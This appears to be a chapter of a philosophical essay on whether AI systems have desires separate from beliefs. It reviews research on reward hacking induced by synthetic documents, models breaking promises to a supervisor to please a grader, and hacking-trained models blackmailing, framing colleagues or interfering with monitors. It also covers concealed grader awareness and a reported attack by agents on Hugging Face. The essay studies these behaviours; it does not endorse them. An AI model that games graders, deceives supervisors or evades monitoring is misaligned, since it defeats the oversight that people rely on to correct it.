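Whether trained systems have aims separate from their beliefs is partly an empirical question, because researchers can give a network new information, or alter the part that seems to direct its behaviour, and watch what it does. If aims and beliefs are separate, the same new belief should affect two systems differently when their aims differ, and editing a system's aim should change what it does without changing what it predicts.

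When researchers in this field say a model believes something, they usually mean that it answers questions and acts as if that thing were true. They don't settle whether it really has beliefs.

### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that a broken program passes. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models would do this more often after being trained on documents about it. They used a language model to write two large collections of documents. One described Anthropic's model Claude as never reward hacking, and the other described it as doing so whenever it can. Neither collection contained an example of reward hacking.

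The researchers trained several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. In a model called Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first collection and fell to 2.9% with the second. In two other models, the rate changed in only one of the expected directions. Some of the original 4.7% may not have been cheating, since a review could count as a hack for using too many superlatives.

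Some claims in the documents were about means and ends, for example that cheating is the most efficient way to get reward. Others were about what Claude is like, for example that it "aims to maximize its reward function above all else". On the Humean view, learning that cheating is an efficient way to get reward should matter only to a model that already tends to seek reward. But learning that Claude aims to maximize reward could work like the sentence about the party in the Smallville resident's biography, by giving a model that plays Claude a different character to play.

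An existing disposition to score well is not a very good explanation of these results. The models had received no training on scores when they read the documents. The largest one reasoned about getting reward in only 0.5% of its answers before reading the documents about a cheating Claude, and in 7.3% afterward. It had probably learned from ordinary text how people who want high marks behave, but it rarely behaved like them until it read that Claude does.

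One result does look like means-end reasoning. The documents about an honest Claude also increased the largest model's reasoning about reward, to 2.2%, although they reduced its reward hacking. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of these documents presented serving the user as the best way to get reward. A model would behave this way if it had become slightly more interested in reward and had learned that honest work earns it. But the same documents described Claude as caring most about what users want, which could also explain why the model cheated less.

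The researchers then gave Haiku models the kinds of training that companies use to make assistants helpful and harmless. This removed almost all of the increase in deception, and attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, though smaller effects often remained. In another experiment, models trained on documents about a cheating Claude showed little interest in reward after training to be helpful. When the researchers later rewarded honest and dishonest solutions alike, every model cheated more, but these models reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had left a tendency that did not show in the models' behaviour until the new training.

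### Changing only what the grader rewards

*Social Priors* (2026) divides the beliefs that researchers implant with such documents into three kinds: facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (such as how its graders work), and claims about how AI systems behave. To learn what a model already wants, researchers should leave out claims about AI behavior, because a model can simply act them out.

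Samuel Marks and colleagues had come closer to this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They taught models what gets high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and the models then behaved accordingly. We would expect this of models that already tended to do whatever gets a high score. But we can't tell from a single change of belief how strong that tendency was before, or whether a model without it would have responded in the same way.

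Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the comparison more carefully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, saved at different points while training on scores made it more capable. Their documents described what the automated grader rewards and what other people want, but never how a model responds.

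Even that does not isolate one belief. In an early test, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law requires a particular programming style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns the grader likes double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users.

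The researchers therefore made two copies of each version of o3 and gave them text in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership favour different things. In one copy's text, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's text says the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish a programming task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the difference between the two rates in log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which allows a fairer comparison when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

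| Version of o3 | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% | 4.2 |

In a different test, where the models could falsify reports, the late version again responded much more strongly than the early one to what the grader supposedly rewarded.

This fits the Humean view well. Both versions read the same documents, so if the belief that the grader rewards honesty were enough to move a model, it should have moved them about equally. Something else must have changed during training, and the obvious candidate is a growing disposition to do what the grader rewards. The researchers had finished training each version before it read the documents, so the disposition also came first, as the priority claim requires.

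In tests of programming style, the effect of conflicts with the grader grew during training, while the effect of other conflicts, such as one between users and the leadership, changed little. This suggests that the late version had not just learned more from the documents or remembered them better, since it should then have become more responsive to the other conflicts too. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations and found none that accounted for the change.

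An opponent of Hume has a better reply, which is that the documents held only some of the model's beliefs fixed, and training may have taught the late version another one, such as that it *should* do what the grader rewards. The new component would then be a judgement and not a separate desire. The rat experiments raise the same difficulty, because the rats' changed attitude to food might have been more like a judgement of its value than a desire for it. The experiment also leaves open whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

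Training specifically in reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models documents saying that the grader prefers one way of building lists or another. Changing the stated preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's programming style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without the training in reward hacking. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points instead of 2. The documents mentioned none of the tricks the models had learned, so the effect of the training apparently extended to preferences it never covered, which is hard to explain by a narrow habit of changing tests.

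According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed moved mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Whether the documents change beliefs

These experiments work only if the documents change what a model believes and little else. Stewart Slocum and colleagues' *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives some reason to think they do. In their tests, models applied what they had read to related questions and stuck to it when challenged, and their internal activity was often similar to their activity for facts they really knew. But how firmly models believed a claim depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and clearly repeated it than on whether they looked realistic. A person who believed whatever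 she read often enough, however implausible the source, would have beliefs, but they would not respond to evidence as beliefs are supposed to.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Models that learn to reward hack often start behaving badly in other ways, perhaps because ordinary text associates cheating with bad character. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent this. To test whether a belief could have the same effect, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find flaws in their tests.

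Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own hacks. The researchers then gave it programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat, and then behaved worse than a model that had never read the documents. On a combined measure that included blackmailing people and framing a colleague, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over several training runs, while the other model scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

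The carefree shopper's unmotivated twin supposedly only repeats the words, but the only evidence for this was her lack of motivation. For the model, there is other evidence. Its approval of hacking affected what it said but not how it learned, since learning to hack still made it behave worse elsewhere. That should not have happened if the model had believed that hacking was harmless in the way it believes ordinary facts.

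A further experiment by Jose and Stastny did succeed. It used documents that associated reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only results make actions right or wrong. When the model trained on them learned to hack, it also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, although they tested only one model and one set of problems.

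Documents can also change dispositions directly. Jose and Stastny's model became more willing to interfere with a monitoring system before it had learned to cheat. In Højmark and colleagues' study, the early version of o3 broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than the change in either one, because if both sets make a model more honest by the same amount, the effect cancels out. But Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check what else the documents had changed.

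### Moving the cheese

Researchers can also look inside a trained system for a goal and edit that goal, instead of giving the system new information. An early experiment of this kind used a network that guides a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the mouse was rewarded for reaching both at once and never had to choose between them. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

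In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied how the network chose. One co-author, Turner, had argued that training an agent on a reward need not make the agent want it. Using three distances in each maze, they predicted with 82% accuracy whether the mouse would go to the cheese, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the length of the path. This is a little like Howard's aversion to the needle, which was stronger when the needle was near.

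Halfway through the network, the researchers found eleven sets of numbers that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced these with the numbers from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the mouse's preferred move at the point where it had to choose in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage was often enough to send the mouse to a square the researchers chose.

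Mini and colleagues call these numbers representations of a goal, but the edits seem to have changed something like a belief about where the cheese was and left the tendency to seek it alone. The mouse behaved as if the cheese were somewhere else, just as the shopper, if persuaded that the supermarket has moved to the next street, will go there with the same desire for food as before. When the edited numbers placed the cheese far from the top right corner, the mouse tended to ignore it, as it sometimes ignored real cheese before the edits.

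Another possibility is that the network resembles Millikan's bee, with one representation that both shows where the food is and guides the animal there. To decide between these possibilities, we would need to know whether the network can use the cheese's location for anything else. If an edit made the mouse avoid the cheese while the eleven sets of numbers still tracked it correctly, that would be good evidence of a separate desire. A disposition to please or to score well does not explain the mouse's behaviour either way, because the mouse went to an empty corner in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

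### Changing a plan

Later research has found plans inside agents that have no built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. The agent had no explicit model of the game. Like the policies without stored values, it might have learned only which moves tend to work.

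The researchers trained simple classifiers to read, from the agent's internal state, which way it would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended the routes from both ends and sometimes abandoned one that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its routes improved.

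They then edited the agent's routes in 200 puzzles, each with a short path and a long one. They changed its internal state so that it represented the squares on the short path as ones it would never enter, and they marked the first step of the long path. The agent solved the puzzle by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits meant to send a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

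These results support the suggestion that training on scores can produce a system that represents future actions and their effects. But Bush and colleagues changed only how the agent pursued its end, which was to push the boxes onto the targets both before and after the edits. We don't know whether some part of the agent could be changed to make it try to keep the boxes off the targets, or whether the end of getting them on is built into every step of its search. So the experiment separates the agent's plan from the end it serves, but does not identify a desire for that end.

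The goal is easier to locate in an agent that receives it as an input, though the agent may not pursue exactly what its designers specified. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that treats resemblance to the goal as an internal reward. It goes to the nearest region that looks like the goal in its own representation, even when it could reach the real goal by a shorter route. The researchers could make it avoid chosen areas by changing what resembled the goal. It is unclear whether the agent mistakes such a region for the goal or is attracted to the region itself, and there may be no difference if it responds only to resemblance.

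### Edits to larger models

Language models also plan for later words. To write "an accountant" and not "a accountant", a model has to choose the article to fit a noun it has not yet written. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) identifies internal features that represent the coming word, and finds that suppressing them makes the model more likely to choose the wrong article, while strengthening them can correct its mistakes. This planning covers a very short distance and does not require the model to want to mention an accountant.

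Attempts to edit goals over longer distances have been less successful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal. The researchers took the model's internal activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place and inserted it into one layer at a time. In 456 attempts, this never changed the next move. The failure is not evidence that the model had no goal. The model had chosen correctly in both grids, so it could respond to the difference. Perhaps it spreads the information across many layers, and the rest of the network outweighs a change to one.

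An edit can also change a robot's behaviour without giving it a new end, if it only disturbs the robot's movements. *ManipScope* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a robot's internal representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. The robot's commands changed, but they favoured the new target by only about half a millimetre on average, and the range of statistical uncertainty included zero.

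Højmark and colleagues summarise the edit that bears most directly on reward-seeking, which Anthropic made while testing its model Claude Fable 5. As training went on, the model increasingly distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat from tasks that were not, and did more unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it to score well. But suppressing the thought of a grader is different from suppressing a desire to please one. A student who forgets that an essay will be marked may put in less effort, although she cares about marks as much as ever.

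### Consistent preferences

We can also look for desires in the choices a language model makes when asked. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would fail, because no set of numbers could give that order. The paper also tests whether models value gambles by their expected utility. More capable models gave more consistent answers, which the paper interprets as evidence that models develop values of their own.

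The answers may depend on how researchers present the question. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If researchers ask each question in both orders and average the answers, every pair of options comes out equal. A utility function that gives everything the same value will then fit perfectly, although the model has no preferences about the outcomes. A model that favours whichever option sounds kinder could produce a detailed and consistent ranking, but it would be ranking the descriptions rather than the outcomes. Researchers should test for this by describing the same outcomes in several ways and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

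Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, a disposition to please could explain the ranking. People who rate a model's answers during training tend to approve of some choices more than others, and a model that has learned what they approve of will choose about as consistently as they approve. Researchers could test this explanation by using contrastive documents to teach one copy of the model that graders reward the usual ranking and another that they reward the reverse. If the copies then ranked the outcomes differently, much of the apparent system of values would be a preference for approval.

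Even a ranking that passed both tests might consist of judgements rather than desires. An auctioneer can rank a hundred paintings by merit without wanting any of them. The choices are also mostly hypothetical, so Kennett and Fine's reply about patients with frontal damage applies here too. Someone who can say what should happen in a story may not be moved to act in the real situation. If the model also had tools and used them, unprompted, to bring about the outcomes it ranked highly, its ranking would be better evidence of desire. The presence claim would then be true of it, but we would still have to find out whether it was moved by its judgements about the outcomes or by something separate.

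### What models write about their reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Reading it seems a simpler way to find out what moves them, but Højmark and colleagues say that a model's reasoning often does not correspond neatly to what it finally does. In one of their transcripts, which they say they picked for being the most striking, the late version of o3 recalls that the leadership wants honesty, works out that an honest reply would fail the grader's tests, and decides to make its promise and break it. This looks like a clear case of an end combined with a means-end belief.

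Their figures show that a model can aim its actions at a grader without writing about it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader. Anthropic found something similar in Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader, although nobody had mentioned one and the model had not written about one.

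Models can also write what they think an evaluator wants to read. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference directly into the prompt, one model sided with users, which looked like loyalty to them, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice. Another model treated the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. This is partly why the researchers used documents instead.

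Stated reasoning still has some value. If a model writes that it is changing a test in order to pass, and stops changing tests when it learns that passing no longer affects its score, its stated reason was probably true. People misreport their reasons too, and we check what the shopper says about hunger against what she does when a neighbour offers her dinner. With a model, researchers can run that check on two copies that were identical until they were given different documents.
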